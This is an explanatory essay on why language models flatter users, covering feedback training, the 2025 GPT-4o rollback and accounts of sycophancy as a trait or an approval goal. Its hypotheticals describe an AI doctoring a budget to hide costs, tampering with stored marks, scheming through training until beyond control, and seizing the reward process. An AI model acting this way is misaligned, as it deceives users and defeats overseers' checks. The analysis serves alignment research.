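# People-pleasing as a character trait and approval as a goal in language models

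## Feedback training and the question of why a model pleases

Language models produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn them into assistants by training them on feedback about their answers, and the resulting assistants often tell people what they want to hear. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, whatever its cause. A sycophantic model agrees, flatters or gives way at the expense of the truth or the person's interests.

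Suppose a user tells such an assistant that she plans to leave her job and sell home-cooked meals by subscription. Her plan omits the cost of delivery, which would wipe out the profit on every meal. The model calls the idea excellent, praises her courage and proposes a launch date. An evaluator, the person or system that scores the model's output, rates the reply highly, and training then makes similar replies more likely.

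The model may have praised the plan because it has something like a people-pleasing character, a standing disposition to respond agreeably to social cues such as the user's excitement, without working out which reply would score best. Or it may have an approval goal, in which case it compared the scores it expected for praise and for criticism, and would have criticised the plan if it had expected criticism to score higher. A third possibility is a learned reflex, in which praise for plans once earned reward and the model still produces it whenever it is given a plan, whether or not the praise serves any purpose. All three would produce the same reply. "Approval orientation" is a neutral name for any tendency to act in ways evaluators like, whichever of these causes it.

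Words like "goal" and "expect" need care when the subject is a neural network. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as a pattern in the model that favours actions it believes will lead to a certain result. The essay offers this definition as a way to predict a model's decisions, without claiming that the network contains a part that resembles a human wish. Even on this modest reading, the question about the business plan can be tested, because the three explanations predict different behaviour in other situations.

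### From raw text to scored answers

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run an enormous quantity of text through a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At each point the network predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Human approval plays no part in this process. The resulting base model continues a text in the manner of its sources. People wrote most of those sources, so they contain flattery and tact as well as blunt criticism. Given the meal-subscription plan, a base model might continue with an investor's rejection, a friend's congratulations or another page of the plan.

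A network converts each token of text into a long list of numbers, then passes the list through a series of layers that each change it. These numbers are the model's activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations differ with every input. After the network has processed the business plan, its activations hold whatever it has computed about the missing delivery cost, the user's hopes and, possibly, the likely reaction of an evaluator. Because a list of numbers is also a point in a space with many dimensions, researchers can look for a direction in that space that is associated with a given behaviour, and can push the activations along it.

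The second stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a smaller set of example answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these answers are written by humans or existing models. The model still learns by imitation, but the new material changes its persona, the character it enacts in conversation. If the example answers are enthusiastic about every plan, the model will tend to copy that enthusiasm.

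Next, developers collect comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes several replies to the same prompt, and a human rater marks which is better. Each mark is a comparison label. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a pairwise comparison can hide how strong the preference was. For example, a rater who finds the candid reply to the business plan slightly better phrased would give the same label as a rater who finds the flattering reply dangerous.

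Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the labels. It assigns each reply a single number, its score r, and the usual method converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as A's score rises further above B's. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The model can then score replies that no person has read. It learns from the raters' choices without direct access to their reasons. If raters chose the warm reply to the business plan because it was better organised, the reward model may still learn to give points for warmth. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) reported that both raters and reward models sometimes preferred a persuasive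 sycophantic answer to a correct one.

With the reward model in place, reinforcement learning can begin. The language model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure changes the weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, often the fine-tuned one, so that what training maximises is roughly

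average score − β × (divergence from the reference model)

where β sets how heavily the drift counts. The penalty limits how far the model can go in search of odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Together, the steps from fine-tuning to this point make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

An episode is one complete attempt at a task during reinforcement learning, from the prompt to the final score. The business plan episode is short, since the model replies to the plan once and the reward model scores the reply. A programming episode may involve hundreds of steps of editing files and running tests before it is scored. Two features of episodes matter for sycophancy. First, events after the episode ends don't change the reward, so it stays the same even if the user loses her savings a year later. Second, the score applies to the whole reply, so a high score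 reinforces the clear layout, the compliments and the silence about delivery costs, even if only the layout earned it.

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends on a checked result, such as whether the code compiles, the tests pass, or the answer matches the key, instead of on whether someone likes the output. Much of the literature calls this RLVR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The blog post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* uses the abbreviation for outcome-based training in general, whether or not a strict verifier supplies the scores. A business plan has no answer key, but a program can check the profit its spreadsheet computes, and compliments don't raise that score. The characteristic failure of outcome-based training is reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task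 as intended.

Many tasks fall between these cases, and for them, developers often have a second language model score answers against a written rubric. The score then depends again on how an answer reads, so approval matters again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this kind of feedback as scalable but liable to inherit the judging model's biases. The blog post *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* sorts the training stages by what each rewards: imitation, human approval, an automatic verifier, or approval from another language model. Its author expects each to cause a characteristic fault. He or she names sycophancy as the most obvious fault of human approval, and attempts to fool the judge as the fault of approval from a model.

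In practice, developers seldom run the stages once and in order; they keep revising the comparison data, the tests and the reward models. OpenAI's list of what its reward signals are meant to capture includes whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. One model can therefore be rewarded partly for being right and partly for being liked, and the weight of each signal affects the resulting behaviour. Sycophancy could begin at any of these stages, including the two that involve no reward.

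### Whose approval

At least four parties are involved with the business plan, and they can want different replies, although the term "human feedback" suggests a single person who is pleased or displeased.

The user would probably enjoy the praise, but on reflection she would also want to hear about the delivery costs before she resigns, so even her approval depends on when she is asked. The rater is often a contractor who reads the exchange afterwards and has no savings at stake. When he works quickly, he may favour whichever reply looks more thorough, and he may not notice that the delivery costs are missing.

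The grader is automated and can make mistakes that no person would. A reward model gives high scores to features that raters favoured in the past. A language model grading with a rubric that requires three risks may give full marks to a reply that lists bad weather, a rival's discount and a broken oven but never mentions delivery.

The developer, the organisation that trains the model, has a view of how the model should reply. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out the company's intended model behaviour, discourages sycophancy. But the developer does not read most of the replies. It designs the scoring and hopes the scores reflect what it wants.

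In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update's training included an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which made ordinary users into raters. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company sided with the users' signals, a decision it later called wrong, and began to withdraw the update within days of the release. By then, a Reddit user had reported that ChatGPT called a joke business idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*.

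The episode shows that a change in scoring can produce more flattery, but it does not settle why the model flattered. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a system that learned to optimise for the question "Does this immediately please the customer?", which comes close to attributing a goal. OpenAI more cautiously suggests that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, may together have weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The published account is consistent with two explanations. Thumbs-up data could have made the model more agreeable in general without giving it any representation of a button or of the person pressing it, or the data could have taught it what the scoring favoured.

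Any claim that a model seeks approval therefore has to specify whose approval. A model that praises a user's plan because she will enjoy the praise might stop if she asked for harsh criticism, whereas one that praises it because a grader gives points for praise might continue. For this reason, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, treats the grader, the user and the developer as separate authorities. The paper uses "grader" broadly, to cover the reward model in training, the scoring system in a test and a monitor that watches the model in ordinary use.

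### The same replies from different causes

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model based on what it does and the score it receives, with no separate check on why the model did it. Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known example in which a program was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The program learned to run to the right, which looked the same as seeking the coin as long as the coin stayed there. They also mention a pneumonia classifier, trained without reinforcement learning, that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease.

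*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes this argument in general terms. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever internal patterns contributed to a high-scoring action, so motives whose pursuit reliably goes along with high reward tend to gain influence, as do habits that happen to produce the high-scoring action. If praise for business plans always scores best in training, that praise could come from a warm disposition, a calculation about the grader, or a stock phrase. All three earn the same reward, so the reward alone gives no grounds for choosing between them. The developer's intended motive, giving the user sound advice, is at a disadvantage in this example because candid replies score lower.

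The advice-giving motive may still survive training. Training rarely continues until a model behaves optimally, and reinforcement cannot strengthen an action that the model never tries. The result therefore depends heavily on the model's starting point, including the habits and characters it absorbed in pretraining. A single general motive such as "get a high score" may be a compact way to do well across many tasks, which would favour an approval goal. Speed would favour habits, which skip the reasoning about what a grader wants. A model may also end up with a mixture, with different parts active in programming tasks and in conversation. These arguments narrow the possibilities but cannot establish which cause produced a particular reply.

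When different causes produce the same replies, the cause matters mainly if conditions change. Developers revise their graders, and most conversations with a publicly released model receive no score. Suppose OpenAI or Anthropic began to reward candour about business plans. A model with an approval goal could change its replies as soon as it had evidence of the new scoring, before any further training. A people-pleasing model, or one with a fixed reflex, would keep praising plans until training changed the disposition or habit.

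An approval goal may be harder to correct than it first appears. Højmark and colleagues argue that training against bad behaviour may change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward and leave its underlying preferences as they were. Such a model would give candid advice when it expected a grader to look for candour, and might return to flattery, or to something else, when it didn't. In tests, it would look the same as a model that cared about the user's savings. A developer has less reason to distrust tests for a people-pleasing trait, since a tester's hopeful plan should bring out the flattery as readily as a customer's does.

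## Approval orientation as a character trait

To call a model a people-pleaser is to attribute a trait to it. A trait is a disposition: when a certain cue is present, a certain type of response becomes more likely. Glass is fragile because it tends to break when something strikes it, and it is fragile even while it sits untouched in a cupboard. In the same way, a model has a people-pleasing trait if social cues make agreeable replies more probable than they would be in an otherwise similar model without the trait:

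P(agreeable reply | social cue, trait) > P(agreeable reply | social cue, no trait)

Typical cues are a user sharing her work, stating an opinion or objecting to a correction. The inequality allows exceptions, so a people-pleasing model may sometimes warn the woman with the meal-subscription plan about her delivery costs, just as a shy person sometimes speaks up at a meeting.

The definition doesn't include an outcome the model is trying to achieve or a search for the act most likely to achieve it. A disposition to agree would lead the model to praise the business plan but would not, by itself, lead it to invent a satisfied customer's testimonial to earn a higher rating than praise would.

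### Why people please

People please each other both with and without calculation. The social psychologist Edward E. Jones studied the calculated kind in *Ingratiation, a social psychological analysis* (1964), which treated it as strategic behaviour "illicitly designed to influence a particular other person" in that person's view of one's qualities. According to the educational publisher JoVE, an ingratiator may insincerely agree with a powerful person on important issues while disagreeing on minor ones to avoid suspicion, and may flatter people for qualities they want approval for but lack confidence in. A chatbot that worked this way might criticise the name of a user's meal company but praise its finances, and the user would be wrong to take the criticism as a sign of candour.

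Many people please others without doing it deliberately. They agree because disagreement makes them uneasy and a smile relieves them. Steven Byrnes, who writes on neuroscience and AI safety, proposes a mechanism for this, which he calls Approval Reward, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). He argues that when two friends are paying attention to each other, signs that one feels good trigger a reward signal in the other's brain, and signs of displeasure trigger a negative one. He thinks the same signals occur when a person only imagines what her friend would think, and that this explains why people take pride in following norms when nobody is watching.

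In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes distinguishes an innate drive, which is a brain circuit that produces reward, from the desires a person learns because of it. If a thought regularly comes just before a reward, the thing thought about begins to seem good in itself. Someone with Approval Reward therefore comes to want others to like her, even if it gets her nothing else. The circuit is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says in the discussion under *Social drives 2* that, to his knowledge, nobody has identified some of the groups of neurons it requires.

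Byrnes also says that a person may seek prestige purely as a means to an end. He was answering a reader's question about sociopaths, in whom he thinks Approval Reward is very weak. So two people can give the same audience the same compliments, one because he enjoys its approval and the other because he needs its votes.

Adam Smith distinguished between behaving so that others will like us and feeling obliged to do what they expect. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) are more interested in the second motive, which is less tactical because people feel it without expecting a reward. An assistant's flattery might resemble this sense of obligation more than a wish for affection. The user's excitement sets up an expectation of praise, and the reply conforms to it.

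People-pleasing can look calculated even when it isn't. Researchers at the Center for Evolutionary Psychology argue that pride evolved to motivate people to do things that make others value them more, when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. If they are right, natural selection shaped the feeling to reflect that tradeoff, so a proud person can follow it without working out the tradeoff. Reinforcement learning could do the same for a model by reinforcing praise that scores well, so that the finished model praises without comparing scores. Even if a model's flattery is well suited to winning approval, an observer can't conclude that the model worked out how to win it.

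Byrnes doubts that outside rewards alone would produce anything like human pride. If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes expects the robot would learn to want to be noticed following them, with a deceptive undercurrent. Language models also receive outside rewards, but they first learn to imitate people, most of whom have Approval Reward, and Byrnes attributes the models' approval-like behaviour to this imitation. He takes no position on whether this behaviour will last as models become more capable.

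### How narrow a trait can be

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris doubt that people have traits as broad as words like "honest" and "kind" suggest. Their view, situationism, rests on experiments in which small changes in circumstances greatly affect how people behave. In a well-known one, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus to give a talk, past a man slumped in a doorway. About 63% of the students with time to spare offered help, compared with 10% of those in the greatest hurry. In *Lack of Character* (2002), Doris accepts that people have stable dispositions but thinks most of them are local. For example, someone may be reliably brave when sailing in rough weather with friends but timid everywhere else.

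Psychologists who defend broad traits reply that a single occasion is a poor measure, and that differences between people become much steadier when researchers average behavior over many occasions. Both sides can be right, because a person's average behavior may predict their average next year well but their behavior on a particular occasion poorly.

Applied to language models, the objection is that "people-pleasing" may name several dispositions, and a model can have one without the others. A model might praise weak essays but still correct a user's arithmetic, or flatter users when acting as a companion but criticise their work when reviewing code. Its behaviour in one situation is then weak evidence of its behaviour in others, unless something links the dispositions.

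### The persona selection model

One theory of where an assistant's character comes from connects people-pleasing as a trait with approval as a goal. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, describe an AI assistant as something like a character in a story that the network is writing. They present the idea as one that many others had already discussed.

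The theory begins with pretraining, where a network can't predict a novel or a forum argument well without representing the people in it, including what they want and what they hide. Marks and colleagues give the example of a base model prompted with the start of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. The model continues the story by having David secretly want the job himself and write her a lukewarm reference. By the end of pretraining, the network can produce an enormous range of such characters, both sincere and insincere.

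Developers then present the network with dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". At first, the network has only a spread of guesses about who this Assistant is. It might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training episode then acts as evidence, and characters who would have given the reinforced reply gain weight while the others lose it. If training worked exactly like updating on evidence, the rule would be:

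P(character | reply) ∝ P(character) × P(reply | character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network begins with three guesses about the Assistant, and training reinforces praise for the flawed business plan.

| Character | Weight before | Chance of praising the plan | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid adviser | 60% | 10% | 16% |
| Eager people-pleaser | 30% | 80% | 63% |
| Salesman who wants her custom | 10% | 80% | 21% |

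The people-pleaser gains the most weight, but the salesman's weight also doubles, and the ratio between them stays at three to one because both would praise the plan equally often. On this theory, an assistant becomes a people-pleaser instead of a schemer only if pretraining made the people-pleaser more likely to begin with, or if other episodes favour it. A character can also have an approval goal, so the theory doesn't by itself favour the trait over the goal.

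After training, the model can still play a range of characters, and the conversation narrows that range further. Marks and colleagues don't claim the Assistant is one consistent person in every context. They also think the strict version of the theory, in which fine-tuning only changes the weights given to existing characters, is probably too strong.

The theory implies that related traits occur together. Someone who praises a doomed business plan is also likely to apologise when he has done nothing wrong, abandon a correct answer when challenged, and put off giving bad news. Training a model only to praise business plans should therefore make it somewhat more likely to do these other things in unrelated conversations. If the training taught only a reflex, the effect would be limited to business plans and things that resemble them.

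The best evidence for this kind of spread comes from other traits. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests began to express a desire to harm people. The same training did not have this broad effect when the users' prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that inserting a flaw on request is ordinary compliance, while inserting one unasked suggests malice. By the same reasoning, training a model to give praise should have less of a broad effect if the users in the training examples had asked for encouragement.

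Studies of networks' internals support the theory more directly in the case of sycophancy. Researchers found features that are active when the network reads human flattery in pretraining text, and artificially strengthening those features made the Assistant sycophantic. Related work found persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Marks and colleagues point out that this evidence may make the theory seem to explain more than it does, because features left over from pretraining may simply be easier to interpret than new ones.

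A language model could have broader traits than the people it learned from. It learns from descriptions of people, and novelists and gossips tend to make characters more consistent than the experiments suggest real people are. This may answer the situationist objection to the prediction, which is that if people's traits are not consistent across situations, the traits of a model that imitates people should not be either. No experiment described here directly tests whether models have broader traits than people.

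### Agency outside the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's character accounts for everything an AI assistant does. They are unsure whether all of the model's agency belongs to the Assistant or some of it lies elsewhere in the network. By agency they roughly mean goal-directed behaviour, in which an agent prefers some futures to others, predicts where its actions would lead, and acts to bring about the futures it prefers. Pursuing approval as a goal would require something like this.

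In one case that Marks and colleagues imagine, a company trains an assistant to keep users engaged, and the network learns a simple mechanism that switches between characters until one holds the user's interest. A user might meet a warm friend one day and a stern coach the next. Neither character wants to keep her talking, but the system as a whole works towards that. If the reward were approval instead of engagement, the system would have a crude approval goal that examining its characters would not reveal. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be much less sophisticated than the characters, and think it might fail in situations unlike its training.

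Marks and colleagues also report an experiment in which training affected more than the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in the user's voice. The user was about to flip a coin, with heads meaning a harmless probability problem and tails a request for help in poisoning a city's water. The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. The network itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into other voices. Marks and colleagues don't think the result does much to settle which explanation is right.

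They expect much larger amounts of post-training, the stage after pretraining, to create more opportunities for agency outside any character. They have the impression that the theory did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they offer no measurement of this.

### Assigning agreeable characters

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested whether language models agree with users more when they play more agreeable characters. They wrote 275 short descriptions of people, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave each one to 13 small models as a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Each model filled in a 40-item personality questionnaire as each character, covering trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. Then, in character, it answered 4,950 prompts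 in which a user stated an opinion and invited agreement. A keyword-matching program scored each answer 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement.

In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often. The correlation in those nine ranged from 0.22 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It was negative in three others, most strongly in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B at −0.48. The smallest model agreed with practically everything, whichever character it played. The paper's abstract gives 2.33 as the largest standardised gap between the more and less agreeable halves of the characters, but the largest in its tables is 1.28.

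The comparison with the ordinary assistant is harder to fit to the trait account. In the same nine models, the average character agreed less than the assistant did with no character assigned. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the strongest correlation, averaged 0.36 on the agreement scale without a character and 0.05 with one. Over 99% of its characters, including nearly all of the agreeable ones, scored clearly below the ordinary assistant. The ordinary assistant may be a more extreme people-pleaser than any of the characters, or much of its agreement may be a reflex triggered by questions like "Don't you agree?", which the instruction to be someone else interrupts. The scores fit either explanation.

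Shah and colleagues assigned the characters by prompt, so their result mainly shows that many small models can imitate agreeable people. It doesn't show that feedback training gives an assistant an agreeable character of its own. The prompts also asked for opinions, and agreeing with an opinion need not involve saying anything false. Finally, the average over 33 topics could hide the narrow dispositions that Doris describes.

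### The anxious planner

Some people who are anxious to please also plan how to do it. In the discussion under *Social drives 2*, Byrnes describes a woman named Carol who deeply admires another, Doris. If Doris values loyalty, Carol will act loyally, and she may also get angry at a disloyal third person, because she expects Doris to infer that Carol cares about loyalty too. Carol is motivated by how pleasant it feels to imagine Doris's good opinion, but she chooses what to do by predicting what Doris will conclude.

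A strict reading of the definition of a people-pleasing trait excludes Carol, since she works out what will win approval. That reading is too strict to be useful, because it would also exclude almost everyone who has thought about how to word a compliment. The range of acts she considers is a better test. If Carol considers only agreeable acts and picks one that eases her anxiety, Doris's attention has already fixed the type of response and the planning fills in the details. If she would also spread a lie about a rival, or turn cold because Doris respects aloofness, depending on which she expected to raise Doris's opinion of her most, then she has an approval goal, even if it arose from anxiety. Many people are somewhere in between, so the boundary is a matter of degree.

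The same applies to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If such a model considered whether to praise the user's courage or her recipes first, that would be compatible with a people-pleasing trait. An approval goal would become the better explanation if the model considered citing an invented market survey because it expected proof to please her more than praise, or if it switched to harsh criticism after learning that she gives her critics the highest ratings.

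## Approval as a goal pursued by any means

A model with an approval goal chooses its acts by how much approval it expects them to win, whatever kind of act that turns out to be. The idea fits in one line:

a* = argmax over a of Σₒ P(o | a, beliefs) × approval(o)

Here a is an act available to the model, such as a particular reply or a command that changes a file, and o is an outcome that might follow. P(o | a, beliefs) is the probability of o if the model performs a, according to the model's beliefs, which may be wrong. The term approval(o) is how much the evaluator approves if o occurs. Multiplying probability by approval for each outcome and adding the products (Σₒ) gives the act's expected approval. Argmax over a selects the act with the highest expected approval, and a* is that act.

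Suppose the woman with the meal-subscription plan gives her budget to a model that can edit files, and an evaluator will score the result out of ten. The model might expect the following (the numbers are invented).

| Act | Marks the model expects | Expected approval |
|---|---|---|
| Praise the plan | 70% chance of 8, 30% chance of 3 | 6.5 |
| Warn her about the delivery cost | 50% chance of 9, 50% chance of 3 | 6.0 |
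| Praise the plan and rearrange the budget to hide the gap | 90% chance of 9, 10% chance of 0 | 8.1 |
| Alter the stored mark | 20% chance of 10, 80% chance of 0 | 2.0 |

The rule selects the doctored budget. If the model predicted that this evaluator would always look for missing costs, the honest warning might be certain to earn a 9, and the rule would select it. If the model found the password to the database of marks, so that tampering worked 95% of the time, tampering would have the highest expected mark, 9.5. The rule compares flattery, good work, concealment and tampering only by their expected marks.

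Like the earlier definition of a motivation, the choice rule describes a model's choices and makes no claim about its internal workings. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contrasts two approaches. Some researchers attribute goals to a system wherever that helps predict its behaviour, while others assume that goals correspond to distinct internal states they can measure. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The choice rule takes the first, behavioural approach, and it can still be wrong about a given model, such as one whose praise doesn't depend on what it expects the evaluator to want.

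### What the rule leaves open

The phrase "approval as a goal pursued by any means" doesn't specify whose approval counts. A model tutoring a student may write her essay for her if it pursues her approval, but refuse to write a single sentence if it pursues the approval of a teacher who reviews the transcripts. An observer who saw only the refusals might think the model was acting on principle.

The period over which a model seeks approval matters as much. A model that considers only its next reply would praise the business plan. If one rating covered a month of work on the business, the same model might point out the delivery cost in the first week, because a loss discovered in the fourth week would lower the rating. A model that wanted approval over its whole deployment, the period in which the public uses it, might accept a poor rating today to avoid a scandal about flattery that would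 lead the company to withdraw it. With a longer period, the model may give better advice, but it also has more reason to plan ahead.

A model may want approval for its own sake, which philosophers call a terminal goal, or as a means to something else, which they call an instrumental goal. For example, a model might seek good ratings only because its developer retires models that score badly. As long as that remained true, it would act just like a model that wanted the ratings for their own sake. The two models would behave differently if the developer promised never to retire them, since the first would then have no reason to care about its ratings.

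Finally, "by any means" describes the extreme case in which no act is off limits, whereas a real model may have some limits. A model that never lies could still pursue approval with true statements, by praising the woman's recipes at length and not mentioning delivery.

Changing what counts as approval could also remove the incentive to cheat. In *Abstract approval-direction*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposes a design for a controllable agent that picks the act a with the highest V(a), where V(a) is how good its human operator would consider a to be on reflection. In the example, this agent would not doctor the budget, because an operator who thought carefully about it would disapprove, even if the doctored version fooled the evaluator on the day. An agent that maximises the mark it actually receives would still have an incentive to fool the evaluator. However, developers have only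 actual marks to train on, not marks given on full reflection.

### Saints, sycophants and schemers

Ajeya Cotra gave a well-known version of the goal account before ChatGPT was released, in a September 2021 guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes. She imagined an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't read résumés or check references, so must judge applicants by a work trial. Some applicants are saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions, or schemers, who want the money and power for their own plans. Any of them might pass a trial that an eight-year-old designed. The child stands for the people who train a powerful model, and the trial for training.

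In Cotra's account, a sycophant model pursues human approval "very literally and single-mindedly". One of her examples is a financial adviser model that earns approval by making money for its customers, and learns to put them into Ponzi schemes whose returns look excellent. Another is a biotechnology model that secretly releases pathogens it already understands so that it can produce the cures quickly. A journalism model invents stories to attract more readers, and fakes video interviews to support them.

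Cotra uses "sycophant" for a model whose goal is approval, whereas sycophancy usually means a behaviour. A model that praised every business plan out of an agreeable disposition would not be a sycophant in her sense. Her sycophant would be curt with every user if curt replies scored best. Readers who miss the difference may take evidence of flattery as evidence for the dangerous kind of model she describes.

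Cotra expects people to discover some of these acts afterwards and give them very low approval. She doesn't know whether that would turn a sycophant into a saint or teach it to hide them better. The second could happen under the choice rule. If the evaluator gave a doctored budget minus ten marks on catching it, instead of zero, it would still average 7.1 in the invented example, against 6.5 for plain praise. A heavy enough penalty would make plain praise score higher, but the doctored budget's average would rise again as the model got better at avoiding detection.

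Her schemer treats approval as a means to another goal. She imagines a model being trained to design drugs. Early on, understanding chemistry and physics nearly always helps it design better drugs, so training gives it a motive to understand those subjects. Later the model knows enough to work out that it is in training, and that its developers would train this motive away if they noticed it. It then designs drugs exactly as a saint would until it is beyond human control, when it stops seeking approval and turns to physics experiments. During training, this model follows the choice rule as closely as the sycophant does.

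Cotra offers the analogy as an intuition and doesn't claim it is perfect. One weakness is that job applicants have their motives before the interview, whereas a network acquires its motives through the process that tests it. People disagree about whether that process would produce anything like an applicant's ambition. Cotra reports that optimists often expect models to act largely out of habit, or to have goals confined to a specific context, and that some find her three types too human.

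### Seekers of reward, return and influence

The word "approval" can cover both the thing an evaluator rewards and the process of rewarding it. Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the two in a report on whether AI systems will scheme. If training rewards a model for collecting gold coins, the model may come to want gold coins, or it may come to want a good result from the process that counts them. Both motives lead to full reward as long as the process counts correctly. Carlsmith calls the second kind of model a reward-on-the-episode seeker if it values the result for its own sake. In the business plan example, if raters reliably rewarded sound advice, such a model would give sound advice to get the rating.

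Carlsmith's category of reward-on-the-episode seekers is narrower than Cotra's sycophant because it covers only models that seek reward within an episode, which he defines as the stretch of time over which training directly pressures a model to do well. A model that wanted to maximise its reward for all time is not in this category, and counts as a schemer if it starts to seek reward now in order to gain power later. He leaves open exactly what reward-on-the-episode seekers would target. Some might tamper with sensor readings, others might manipulate the person judging, and others might alter numbers in a database. He considers schemers the scariest type, but thinks it plausible that reward-on-the-episode seekers would try to seize control of the reward process if that brought more reward.

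In January 2026, Alex Mallen extended the idea of reward-seeking to a wider family of motives in *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. "Fitness" here means how strongly training and testing favour a motive. A fitness-seeker wants influence over the model's behaviour in deployment, or something that closely leads to that influence, such as reward. Mallen describes three main kinds and argues that there is no special reason to expect reward-seekers rather than the others.

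The reward-on-the-episode seeker is Carlsmith's concept, but here an episode is defined more precisely as the set of actions that share a reward, so it needn't match a conversation. If a model does a task and then receives a separate score for confessing any cheating, the confession is its own episode. A model that cared only about reward on the current episode could cheat on the task and then confess, without acting against its goal in either episode.

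A return-on-the-action seeker cares about the quantity that reinforces one particular action, its return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a model drafts the meal company's budget in one step and a letter to investors in the next, the evaluator scores each step, and γ is 0. The return on the budget is then the budget's own score. A model maximizing the total score would write a plainer budget if that led to a much better letter, but a return-on-the-action seeker would maximize the budget's score regardless of the effect on the letter.

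A deployment influence-seeker is a model with the goal of being the system used after release. It normally seeks high scores because they lead to selection, but it would give up reward if a high score would expose it. Mallen therefore expects it to be harder to catch than a reward-seeker, which might misbehave if credibly offered a reward for it.

Reward on the episode, return on each action, and influence may be comparably plausible goals for a model to learn, for several reasons. Each is a single goal that applies in every situation, which may help it develop across many kinds of training. Pursuing any of them produces roughly the best possible scores. Language models are usually rewarded only at the end of an episode, which makes the return on every action equal to the reward on the episode, so training doesn't favour either of these goals over the other. None of the three requires a schemer's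 additional reasoning that approval is worth having only because it serves some later purpose. Since that reasoning never changes what a schemer does in training, it may disappear, leaving the model seeking influence for its own sake. Developers who discard every model they catch seeking reward may also unintentionally favour influence-seekers.

These are judgements about what training would favour, and the essay includes no experiment measuring how often each kind appears. Mallen also thinks that seeking the return on each action is less plausible if an action is a single token, because the model can do so little computation for each one. Influence-seekers have ways of getting selected that go unused in training, such as giving up reward to stay hidden, and training might remove these, as it would the schemer's reasoning. Mallen doesn't expect clear-cut versions of any of the three, and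 thinks it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

One variant in the essay's appendix is hard to classify as either pleasing users or serving them. This model thinks of itself as a helpful assistant, but training has distorted its idea of what users want to match whatever earns reward. It would praise the business plan because it believed the woman wanted praise. Unlike a plain reward-seeker, it might improve if someone convinced it that she didn't.

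*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen's later note on an earlier essay, lists saying sycophantic things to the user as part of a "kludge", a patchwork of narrow motives that training has tuned to the situations it covered. Writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program is another such motive. A model with this patchwork may flatter as often as a reward-seeker does, but according to the note, it is unlikely to pursue highly unfamiliar strategies competently.

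### Whether reward becomes what a model wants

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that training a model on reward shouldn't be expected to make it seek reward, because reward changes a model by strengthening the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reinforce a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing the rubbish and the bin as it works, so the button strengthens habits such as grabbing rubbish when it comes into view. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no reason to want it pressed, because no thought about the button has ever been reinforced. On this view, raters' marks would teach a language model to praise plans but not to want marks.

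Turner also rejects the inference that selecting for reward must produce something that wants reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, as with the program that learned to run to the right, where the coin always lay. A robot that had come to care about clearing rubbish would even have a reason not to press the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

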